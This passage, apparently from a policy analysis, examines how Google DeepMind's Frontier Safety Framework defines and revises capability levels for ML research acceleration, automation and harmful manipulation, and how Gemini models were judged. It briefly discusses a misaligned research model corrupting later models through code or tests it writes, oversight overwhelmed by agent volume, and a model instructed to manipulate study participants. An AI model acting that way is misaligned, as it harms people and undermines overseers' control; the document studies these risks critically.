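At the slower rate, a model that exactly matched Google's 2024 example would fall short of the 2025 example, so the threshold would be reached later under the new figure. At the faster rate, it would be reached slightly earlier. The two examples are equivalent when algorithms account for half of normal progress, and both cases in the table are fairly close to that.

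These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that doubling the logarithm of effective compute counts as doubling AI progress, although Google has never said how it measures progress. The second is that AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. A model that also helped design better chips would add to the first term, which counts towards total progress but not algorithmic progress. The third is that researchers can triple the pace of algorithmic progress without more computing power for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a model may need to be much more capable to produce either speed-up.

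"Improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" could also mean that the yearly efficiency gain triples, say from threefold to ninefold. Total progress would then be only 1.4 times as fast, so the February 2025 change to 2x would clearly move the trigger later. This is a less natural reading of "pace", but Google did not rule it out. The size of the effect alone therefore does not determine whether the change moved the trigger earlier or later.

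### From possible effects to actual ones

When Google removed "can" in version 3.0, it made models reach the level later. How much later depends on how quickly Google starts using a model. For example, a model that could double the pace of AI progress would reach the version 2.0 level as soon as it was finished. If Google's teams needed six months to build the model into their work and another six months to see faster progress, it would reach the current level a year later, perhaps long after its release.

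There is a good argument for waiting for evidence that research has actually sped up. A test made up of short tasks can easily miss much of what researchers do, such as choosing problems, running long experiments and abandoning ideas that fail. A model might do very well on such a test and change little in practice.

Google added a related argument to its security recommendation in version 3.0. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone", so the weights matter less by themselves. This is plausible, since a thief who copied the weights would not get Google's tools or staff. But a rival laboratory or government with its own tools and staff would gain the same capabilities, whether or not Google had already used them. The stronger protection that Google recommends at this level would come only after the acceleration had happened.

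The new wording also fits poorly with Google's definition of a CCL as a minimal set of capabilities that a model must possess. If two companies had identical models, but only one used its model well, only that company's model would be at the acceleration level. Alert thresholds reduce the practical problem only if Google can predict a model's effect on its research before seeing it, which requires the sort of judgement about potential that the earlier word "can" required.

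### The choice of baseline

In version 2.0, Google compared progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024. "Historical rates" has no dates, and this matters because AI progress was already speeding up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Suppose the earlier pace was a steady 1 and the later pace has been a steady 1.9. Progress at the later pace then looks quite different against different baselines:

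| Baseline | Average pace in that period | How much faster progress is now |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to March 2024 | 1 | 1.9 times |
| All of 2020 to 2024 | 1.135 | About 1.7 times |
| The last two years | 1.9 | No faster |

The same pace of progress could count as close to 2x acceleration, Google's old example, or as no acceleration at all, depending on which years are used as the historical baseline. Google does not use Epoch's index to define its level, and a different index could give other numbers.

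A baseline that moves forward can also miss a gradual rise. If the pace increases by 25% a year, it more than doubles within four years, but it is never more than 25% above the year before. The fixed dates in version 2.0 avoided this problem.

The baseline without generative AI that Google uses for misuse levels does not apply to ML R&D, because Google moved ML R&D out of the misuse section in the same revision. Google could have written a similar baseline for research, such as the pace human researchers would achieve without generative AI.

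### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The definition requires that someone has used the model to accelerate AI development, "resulting in" the faster progress, so a faster pace alone does not meet it. Epoch's index measures how good the best models are, but not why they improved. After April 2024, developers also began training models to reason at length before answering and spent more on computing. Those changes could explain much of the increase even if AI contributed little to the research.

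Suppose the pace of progress doubles, with three-quarters of the increase coming from more staff and computing power and the rest from AI. AI alone would then have raised the pace by 25%. A strict assessor would ask whether 25% is substantial, while a more generous one might conclude that the model has reached the level because progress doubled and AI helped. The wording favours the strict reading, though Google gives no method for working out how much of the increase came from AI.

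A model can also have a large effect without reaching the level. If a shortage of new chips halved the pace of progress, a model that helped researchers enough to make up the loss would double the pace they could manage without it, but progress would only return to its historical rate. Such a model would probably have qualified under version 1.0, which concerned the effect on research and did not mention a historical rate. Read literally, versions 2.0 to 3.1 would exclude it. This gap matters for safety because someone who stole the model and had plenty of chips could use it to make very fast progress.

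The September 2025 rewrite probably means models will reach this level later, mainly because a model must already have had the effect. That isn't certain, because Google no longer gives a figure for "substantially". If it now counts an acceleration of 30%, for example, a model already in wide use might qualify sooner than under version 2.0.

### The automation level

| Part | Machine Learning R&D level 2 (1.0) | Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1 (2.0) | ML R&D automation level 1 (3.0 and 3.1) |
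|---|---|---|---|
| Work | "The AI R&D pipeline" | "The AI R&D pipeline" | The work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" |
| Possible or actual | Possible ("could") | Possible ("can") | Possible ("can") |
| Cost | "A fraction of human labor costs" | "A competitive cost" | "Approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |
| Compared with | Human labour | "Humans augmented by AI tools" | Not stated, but presumably the team |

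The pipeline is the whole process of developing AI, from ideas and experiments to a finished model. In version 1.0, Google thought that automating it cheaply could enable "hyperbolic growth" in AI capabilities. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, in this case because better AI systems are also faster at improving AI. In the simplest example, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, so capabilities would in theory become infinite after two years. Real growth would slow as researchers ran short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. The phrase, which Google dropped in version 2.0, had described a possible result of automation and was not a condition for reaching the level.

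Google removed the word "can" from the acceleration level but kept it in the automation level, which could reverse the order in which a model reaches them. A new model that can replace a team of researchers reaches the automation level as soon as it has that ability, but it reaches the acceleration level only after someone has used it to speed up progress. The strict wording of the acceleration level would matter less for a model that improved in one large jump, because Google recommends stronger protection against theft at the automation level. The wording matters more if models improve gradually and spend years speeding up researchers' work without replacing them.

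### What the model may cost

Version 2.0 changed the cost condition in two ways that have opposite effects. It replaced "a fraction" with "competitive", which is easier to meet because a model that costs only slightly less than people would be competitive. But it also compares the model with people who use AI tools, and they are harder to undercut because they get more done for the same money.

For example, say a research project costs $10 million in human labour. Whether a model qualifies depends on how much AI tools have already reduced that cost:

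| Cost of the project with the model | Cost for people with AI tools | "A fraction of human labor costs" (1.0)? | "A competitive cost" (2.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $10 million | No | Yes |
| $5 million | $4 million | Yes, if half is a small enough fraction | Probably not |
| $3 million | $4 million | Yes | Yes |

Version 2.0 therefore triggers earlier if AI tools save little, and may trigger later if they save a lot. Large savings seem more likely by the time any model can run the whole pipeline, because researchers will probably have very good tools by then too. Those tools might include the model being assessed, and the result would then depend on whether people still add enough to the model's work to justify their pay.

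Version 3.0 no longer mentions people with AI tools. It presumably compares the model's cost with the team's costs at the time, including any tools the team uses. "All-inclusive" may also cover the computing power for experiments, which can make a large difference in the cost of the research work small relative to the total. Suppose a team spends $10 million on staff and $40 million on experiments. Replacing the staff with a model that costs $20 million doubles the cost of the research work but raises the total by only 20%, from $50 million to $60 million, which an assessor might call "approximately comparable". If Google includes experiments, the cost condition is easier to meet than it would be if only labour were compared. If "all-inclusive" covers only salaries, benefits and office space, the change makes much less difference.

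### Two readings of "any team"

"Any" in Google's definition could mean "every" or "at least one". The definition is worded like "She can beat any player in the club", which means that she can beat all of them. But an assessor uses it as a condition for deciding whether a model has reached a level, as in "Tell me if she beats any player in the club", where one win is enough.

On the **every-team reading**, the model must be able to do the work of whichever team Google picks, including the one whose work is hardest to automate. On the **one-team reading**, it only needs to replace the team whose work is easiest to automate. A model might be able to replace a small team that adjusts training settings and compares the results years before it could replace a team that invents new kinds of model.

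The practical difference could be very large. Suppose Google has 50 teams that do equal amounts of work, one after another, and a model works ten times as fast as each team it can replace.

| What the model can automate | Total time, if each team needs 1 unit | Speed-up | One-team reading | Every-team reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team | 49 + 0.1 = 49.1 | 2% | Reached | Not reached |
| 49 teams | 1 + 4.9 = 5.9 | About 8.5 times | Reached | Not reached |
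| 50 teams | 5 | 10 times | Reached | Reached |

The one-team reading includes a model that hardly affects the total, while the every-team reading excludes one that makes research more than eight times as fast. The excluded model would reach the acceleration level once Google had used it to speed up research that much. Real teams work in parallel, so the figures would differ, but one slow team can still delay the others.

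Google's reasons for the level strongly favour the every-team reading. Google says a model at this level could let an actor quickly reach capabilities "much more powerful than those in the other CCLs", which could be catastrophic. It also recommends the framework's highest security level. A model that could replace only one small team would not justify that warning or that level of security.

On the one-team reading, version 3.0 triggers earlier than version 2.0, leaving aside any change in the cost condition. On the every-team reading, a model could reach either version's level first. A model might do each team's work well but be unable to choose between projects or combine the results, and so reach the new level without being able to run the whole "pipeline" that the old level describes. Another model might run a complete pipeline by its own methods but fail at some specialised job that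 a Google team does, and so reach only the old level. I would expect few models to stay between the two levels for long.

If agents take over most of a team's programming, its members may spend their time deciding which experiments to run. The phrase "the work of any team" could then mean everything the team produces or only what its members still do themselves. The second meaning makes the level harder to reach each time Google automates something, because people keep moving to tasks that models cannot do. Google could prevent this by fixing the comparison to the work its teams did in a stated year.

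### From misuse to misalignment and structural risks

Google first treated AI research purely as a misuse risk. In version 1.0, it was concerned that mismanaging a model at the lower research level could help malicious actors develop their own advanced AI. It said this could increase harm if AI models by then had the kinds of capability described in the other CCLs. Most of the danger at the research levels therefore depended on capabilities in the other domains.

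In version 3.0 Google gave three reasons for concern about models that accelerate AI progress. These capabilities may indicate a greater ability to undermine human control, and they may encourage companies to deploy models more widely, which increases the risk. Only the third reason, the spread of powerful models through outside attackers, came from the earlier versions. Google also revised its rationale for the automation level. Version 2.0 referred to the powers that unrestricted access could give "an actor", which version 3.0 changed to "an actor (or AI systems)".

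Flynn and colleagues gave two explanations for the change. Models at these levels have the potential for "undirected action", and companies are likely to build them into how they develop and deploy AI. A misaligned research model could affect later models through the training code it writes or the tests it designs. This is harder to catch when AI works quickly. If AI agents make 2,000 changes a day, a reviewer who can check 20 sees only 1% of them. This could be dangerous even if nobody steals or misuses the model, so Google extended its reviews to some internal uses.

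Version 3.1 put ML R&D and misalignment into one domain and named "misalignment, misuse and structural risks" as the routes to severe harm. Google does not define structural risks, even in its new glossary. The term usually refers to harm that comes from the way institutions and incentives interact, without any one person or model intending it. For example, competing companies might shorten their safety tests, or AI might advance too fast for governments to write rules. Google seems to mean this when it says that research capabilities may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks".

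Widening the domain does not affect the point at which a model reaches either level, because the definitions depend on speed and automation, however the harm comes about. But it makes the wording of the acceleration level harder to defend. When Google was concerned only with misuse, it could argue that a model kept safely inside the company did little harm before release. If internal research is itself a source of danger, some of the dangerous activity will already have taken place by the time research has accelerated enough for the model to reach the CCL. The TCL for stealth and situational awareness covers part of this earlier period, but only for models that can get past basic oversight.

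### Google's own progress as evidence

Google explained in version 3.0 how it might assess the research levels, and repeated most of the explanation in version 3.1. Google is less worried here than usual that outsiders will try harder than its own testers, because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does. It may therefore judge whether a model is near a research level by using both its tests and information about how much AI has accelerated its own research.

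The argument is sound for most outsiders. A criminal group has every reason to try harder than Google to build a weapon with Gemini, but hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies could try harder than Google to build a better AI model. The argument is weaker for other leading companies. A competitor might put the same effort into research but reorganise its work around AI agents more thoroughly, and so get more from the same model. Google's own progress would then understate what the model could do.

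This evidence is also harder for people outside Google to check. An independent tester can run a model on a set of research tasks, but only Google can see how quickly its experiments lead to better models. The GovAI reviewer complains that version 3.1 still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability", a criticism that is especially relevant here. Google says only that it "may" use such information, and the framework does not specify which measures qualify. Hours saved, lines of code written and experiments completed are easy to count, but each can rise without a matching rise in AI progress.

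Version 3.0 also allowed Google to base the alert threshold for the research levels on this information instead of on test scores. Google removed that sentence in version 3.1, which lets it base the alert thresholds for all CCLs on test results, expert assessments and other information. An alert for ML R&D can therefore still depend heavily on evidence that only Google has.

### What Google disclosed in 2026

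Google's fullest statement about its own progress is in the October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which includes a "holistic assessment" of ML R&D risks. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Mowshowitz lists the assessment of automation within Google DeepMind as one of three new assessments in the report. He also quotes a summary in which Google names the levels it cannot rule out Argon approaching, and neither research level is among them.

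The two findings are compatible. Suppose programming takes up 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times as fast. Programming then takes 6% of the original time and the rest still takes 70%, so the whole project is only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Large gains in one part of the work can therefore leave AI progress well below Google's old example of 2x. Whether a gain of 1.3 times would count as "significant" in the report, or "substantial" in the framework, is a matter of judgement.

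Thousands of Google employees use the model for programming, research and writing, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. In Google's examples, Argon agents are helping to move large codebases, some with more than 800,000 lines, from C and C++ to Rust, and the model found memory improvements that freed over 300 tebibytes in Google's data centres. In another example, it reduced the resources that quantum algorithms need by 40% compared with a published baseline.

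These examples show that Google uses Argon widely, but they are weak evidence about the acceleration level. Moving old code to a new language is not AI research, and neither is work on quantum algorithms. The memory savings are the most relevant, because they free computing resources that Google could use to train or run models, but a one-off gain would do little to change the yearly rate of progress.

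Google's first finding, that Argon has not significantly accelerated research so far, fits the current wording of the acceleration level well, since a model reaches that level only if someone has used it to speed up progress. The 2025 wording, in version 2.0, would also have required Google to consider how much faster research could become if its teams made full use of Argon, which the finding does not address.

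## Harmful manipulation, added in September 2025

Google added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Before then, a model could be extremely good at manipulating people without reaching any capability level for it. Google kept the definition unchanged in version 3.1.

Google treats manipulation as a misuse risk, so a typical case is a fraudster who sets up a chatbot to give bad investment advice. The level excludes chatbots that manipulate their users without being told to.

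### The parts of the definition

| Part | Google's wording | What Google has specified | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Manipulative capabilities" | Nothing in the framework, though its researchers define manipulation elsewhere | Whether honest persuasion counts |
| Reliability | "Systematically" | Nothing | Across how many people, topics or countries |
| Size of effect | "Substantially change beliefs and behavior" | Both must change | By how much, and for how long |
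| Setting | "Identified high stakes contexts" | No list in the framework | Which contexts count |
| Contact | "Over the course of interactions with the model" | People must deal with the model itself | One conversation or several |
| Baseline | "Additional" | No generative AI | Whether to compare with written material or a human persuader |
| Harm | "Expected harm at severe scale" | Nothing | How much harm is severe |

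"Identified" implies that Google has a list of contexts. When it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had concentrated on the high-risk domains that its experts judged "least remote", but its description of the threat did not name them. The best clue is a later study by Google DeepMind researchers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation in public policy, finance and health, and left mental health, companionship and romance for future work. If Google's list covers the same three domains, a romance scam would be hard to classify, because the loss is financial but the manipulation takes place within a relationship.

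The word "interactions" is also ambiguous. It could mean several exchanges in one conversation, which Google tests, or repeated conversations over weeks, which its published tests do not cover. Neither meaning covers a common worry about AI and propaganda, which is that a model could write thousands of fake news articles for someone else to post. Such a model does not interact with the people who read the articles. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) confirms that Google means "direct human-AI interactions".

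### What "exploratory" means

In version 3.0, Google called both manipulation and misalignment "exploratory", but only the misalignment levels lacked criteria for accepting the risk. The manipulation level had the same criteria as the CBRN and cyber levels.

For manipulation, "exploratory" means that the research is at an early stage and that Google may substantially change the level or its way of assessing it. The level still binds Google while it is in force. Version 3.1 made the criteria for accepting the risk slightly firmer by replacing version 3.0's "if, for example", which had left room for other grounds, with "if".

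### Where the level came from

Flynn and colleagues say the level "builds on and operationalizes" Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The threat model for Gemini 3 Pro draws on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide freely, and it occurs even if the manipulation fails. Outcome harm is the result of successful manipulation, such as lost money, injury, distress or damage to democracy.

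Google used only the second half of this distinction, explaining that its framework concerns capabilities and therefore focuses on outcome harms. A model that constantly tried to frighten its users but never changed their minds would not reach the level.

The EU may also have influenced the new level. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the AI Act, specifies four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. METR (2025) linked to the code's safety and security chapter in a sample company framework in August 2025, so the code was public before version 3.0. METR used the same four risks as the primary categories in the November edition.

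Manipulation was the only one of the four risks without a level in version 2.0 of Google's framework. In version 3.0, Google also promised to check whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", a central term in the EU's rules. The GovAI reviewer has the impression that Google relies on one framework to meet its legal obligations. If that is right, Google would have a practical reason to cover all four risks.

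But Google has not said that the code influenced the level. Flynn and colleagues credit only Google's research, and Google does not list the code in its footnote of documents that informed version 3.0. The research also began before the code existed. Influence from the EU is plausible, but the public evidence cannot show whether Google would have added the level anyway.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

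Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each participant rated an opinion or preference from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards that argued for one side. Participants then rated the same opinion or preference again and chose whether to act on it.

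The actions involved small stakes that seemed real. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition or give up part of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a real bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they could give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

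The model had a hidden goal in both conditions. In one, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. An AI judge then checked the policy conversations for eight such tactics and found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

| Domain | Effect of the model compared with the cards |
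|---|---|
| Finance | More people strengthened or reversed their view, and more staked money |
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view, and more signed petitions, but there was no significant effect on donations |
| Health | More people reversed their preference if the model had orders to manipulate, but there was no significant effect on behaviour |

The extra manipulation often made no difference to how well the model changed minds. In public policy, for example, it did about as well without instructions to manipulate as with them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, and turning people against an out-group with more. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons, and correlations alone do not show which tactics work.

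Results in one domain did not predict results in another, and Indian participants differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The interpretation of "systematically" therefore matters. If it requires success across countries and domains, these results are evidence that the model does not meet the critical capability level, but finance alone might be enough if the model only has to succeed reliably in one identified context.

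The experiments do less to clarify what "substantially" means. The researchers counted a person who moved from 49 to 51 on the scale as having reversed their view, but not one who moved from 95 to 55. Google has not published the figure for its manipulation alert threshold, which Gemini 3 Pro did not reach. The researchers could not test the harm condition directly because causing severe harm in an experiment would be unethical. King acknowledges that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, and says Google plans to study more personal topics, audio, video and AI agents.

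### AI against skilled human persuaders

A June 2026 preprint, since revised, gives stronger evidence of how persuasive AI has become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on UK policy in text chats. The models came from several companies and included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

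The table shows how far each group moved people's views on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
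| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its main advantage therefore seems to be how much information it can produce.

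In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3p per person, compared with 6.6p for professional canvassers. But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they found no remaining effect on donations.

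### Why persuasion alone does not reach the level

These results do not show that any of the models had reached Google's level. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is a change in behaviour but not a harm. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade with information, which Akbulut and colleagues would call rational persuasion if the facts are sound and people can weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

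Manipulation is hard to distinguish from honest argument in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people's sense that their conversation partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Making many claims regardless of whether they are true looks closer to manipulation than to honest argument. Google's main test does not separate the two, because it counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. An assessor who relied on that test alone could treat an honest but very persuasive model as manipulative.

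Even a manipulative model needs enough victims to cause severe harm. Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to sell a worthless fund. It persuades an extra five people in every hundred to invest, compared with what the fraudsters could achieve without generative AI, and each victim loses $10,000. If 100,000 people talk to it, the added harm is:

**100,000 people × 0.05 × $10,000 = $50 million**

With two million people, it is $1 billion. The model is equally manipulative in both cases, but if expected harm means total harm, it might reach the level only in the second. If the smaller fraud did not count as severe, no Tracked Capability Level would cover it, because Google has not created one for manipulation.

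The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Google's experiments compare a chatbot with written cards, but a fraudster without generative AI could also hire people to talk to victims. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human persuaders is therefore closer to the choice a misuser would face. In that comparison, the AI adds 4.6 points over elite debaters, compared with 12.9 over an unrelated chat. Cost may matter more than skill. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation, and a misuser could run an AI model in thousands of conversations at once. An experiment that measures one conversation at a time doesn't capture this part of the uplift.

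Whether fading effects reduce the danger depends on the harm. A victim who transfers money during the conversation has lost it even if the belief is gone a month later, while a campaign to change an election result needs the effect to last until people vote. Google's definition has no minimum duration, so both cases could count.

Google argues against costly protection for the model's weights on the grounds that harm from manipulation develops slowly and that society can defend itself. The fading effects give the first point some support. The second looks weaker, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing false claims, and earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Google has not named any particular social defences.

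## What reaching a level sets off, and how Gemini models have been judged

The wording of a Critical Capability Level (CCL) matters because of what Google has to do once a model meets it. Google runs early warning evaluations on a model and compares the results with an alert threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, Google draws up a response plan and decides whether the model has reached the CCL. If it has, Google can release the model only after a governance body has approved a safety case for it.

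### How the steps changed

| Step | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Google tests | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before a model's first external release, and again after a material gain in capability | As in 3.0, but the gain must also cast doubt on the earlier risk judgement |
| Margin below the CCL | The same two intervals | No figure | No figure | "Marginally earlier" than the CCL |
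| Response to an alert | A plan, with a pause or other steps if safeguards are not ready | A plan, which may include a pause | A plan, which may include more testing | A plan, which may include a new alert threshold |
| Model below every level | No rule | No rule | Risk acceptable | Risk acceptable |
| What needs a safety case at a CCL | Not settled | General public release | Any external release, plus large-scale internal use at the research levels | External release, plus high-risk internal use at the research levels |

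The sixfold increase in effective compute that served as a margin in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* corresponds, by Google's rough estimate, to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, one of the illustrative rates used above for AI research, a sixfold increase takes:

**ln 6 ÷ ln 15 = 1.79 ÷ 2.71 = 0.66 years, or about eight months**

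Since version 2.0, the margin has only had to cover the time until Google's next round of tests. Google published results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and for Gemini 3 Pro that November. A margin that covered three to four months could be about half as wide as the old one, so an alert may now come when a model is closer to the CCL. Google can widen the margin if progress speeds up.

Google has also softened its response to an alert. In version 1.0, it promised a pause or other steps if safeguards were not ready. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the response plan "may involve" a pause, and version 3.0 does not mention one. Google still needs an approved safety case to release a model that has reached a CCL, but it can keep developing the model as long as it considers the weights secure enough.

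Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) made the most important change for the definitions by introducing the rule that a model below every CCL poses an acceptable risk. A CCL's definition now also determines which models Google can clear without a safety case, so rewording it so that models reach the level later lets Google clear more of them. Google can still add safeguards to a model below every level, and says it does, but the framework doesn't tie those safeguards to a CCL.

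In practice, Google uses a third verdict between "reached" and "not reached". Google says that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. This is more cautious than the framework, under which Google's duties apply when an assessment indicates that the model has reached the level. Doubt can therefore trigger safeguards, at least while Google keeps to this practice.

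### Which uses need approval

In version 2.0, Google required an approved safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions. A preview for selected companies did not need one. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to every external release. Version 3.1 added an exception that lets Google skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the remaining risk would be acceptable even with a model that had reached a level. This seems reasonable, because Google has to assume the worse result.

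Version 3.0 also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models at the two research levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. The change would add uses such as ten engineers rewriting Google's access controls with a model, and drop uses such as 50,000 employees summarising emails with it. The newer test targets dangerous uses more directly, but it relies on Google to recognise which uses are risky.

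Version 3.1 also makes it easier to skip a full reassessment of an updated model. Under version 3.0, a material gain in performance was enough to require one. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, and Google may use lighter versions of its tests to decide. A model that had become much better at coding could therefore avoid the full assessment if Google judged that it was still well below every level.

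The framework no longer identifies who makes the final decision. Version 2.0 named three councils that could approve response plans, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer instead to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the new governance section for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. This matters more for vaguely defined levels, because whoever makes the decision must also interpret the definition.

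### Duties at a Tracked Capability Level

Reaching a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) sets off a shorter process than reaching a CCL. For a model at the CBRN TCL, Google has to develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and approve that assessment before an external release. For a model at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, it also has to repeat the assessment periodically and consider high-risk internal uses. Google doesn't have to write a safety case for either level.

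Neither TCL has a recommended security level. Google only has to judge that its protection of the weights is adequate, which it can do by showing that other companies protect similar models to the same degree. Its disclosure policy also covers only CCLs. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform the authorities where that would help.

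### Recommended security levels

| Capability level | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber autonomy | 2 | Dropped | – |
| Cyber uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | – | 2 | 2+ |
| ML R&D uplift, later acceleration | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ML R&D autonomy, later automation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, later the stealth TCL | None | None | None |
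| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | None | None | Dropped |
| CBRN TCL | – | – | None |

Level 2 may include controls on who can access a model, secure storage and intrusion detection. Level 2+ adds measures such as background checks, insider-threat teams and round-the-clock incident response. At Level 3, Google may add measures that stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own, and at Level 4 it may isolate the weights and harden its data centres. Google describes Levels 3 and 4 as building on the level below, so the change from 2 to 2+ may have strengthened them slightly even though their numbers stayed the same.

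The table shows recommendations, and Google can accept less protection. Since version 3.0, it may decide that a model's protection is adequate because other companies protect similar models no better, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A careless competitor could therefore lower the protection Google has to provide. Google argues that strongly protecting one model achieves little if thieves can get the same capabilities elsewhere.

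Reaching a level also doesn't change security if Google already meets the recommendation. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its security was already in line with Level 2, which it recommended for the CBRN CCL. Whether the model had reached that CCL therefore affected the safeguards on what users could do with it, but not the protection of its weights. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro lists security measures without naming a level, so it doesn't show whether the model would have met the later 2+ standard.

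### Google's verdicts on Gemini models

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, when version 2.0 of the framework was in force. Fortune (2025) reported that the model came out without a safety report, which critics called a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published evaluation results later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison from that July, rates the detail of Google's CBRN results as moderate and that of Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to pass the cyber alert threshold, but it stayed below the CCL. Google later named Deep Think as the first model to pass the CBRN alert threshold, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had not passed it.

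Google has given the fullest results for the next two models in the table. It judged Deep Think under version 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0.

| Domain | 2.5 Deep Think: result | 2.5 Deep Think: verdict | 3 Pro: result | 3 Pro: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Experts saw substantial uplift in some parts of an attack | Above the alert threshold, CCL undecided | Experts saw minimal uplift, mostly saved time | Below both |
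| Cyber uplift | 4 of 12 hard tasks | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL | 11 of 12 hard tasks, then 0 of 13 in a newer set | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL |
| Cyber autonomy | 73 of 76 easy, 13 of 13 medium and 3 of 13 hard tasks | Below the CCL | No test | No level |
| ML R&D | 0.96 on RE-Bench | Below the alert threshold, "likely" below the uplift CCL | Better than 2.5 models, especially on two tasks | Below both |
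| Harmful manipulation | No test | No level | More effective than written cards, but not than 2.5 Pro | Below both |
| Instrumental reasoning | 3 of 11 awareness tests, 1 of 4 stealth tests | Below both CCLs | 3 of 11 awareness tests, 1 of 4 stealth tests | Below both CCLs |

The CBRN assessment of Deep Think was the closest either model came to a CCL. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), 8 internal and 7 external experts tried to get help from the model with selected attack scenarios. They then estimated how much the model's help would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates, together with the model's general abilities, were the main reason for the alert. Google could not yet say whether the model had reached the CCL and decided to study the question further.

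Google released Deep Think anyway, with safeguards. It blocked dangerous answers, limited how often people could use the model, and set up automated monitoring with human review of suspicious requests. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before launch. Google therefore did much the same work after an undecided verdict as it would have after a positive one. The undecided verdict also let Google launch without waiting for a final answer, and the outside CBRN and cyber testers had delivered only interim results by then.

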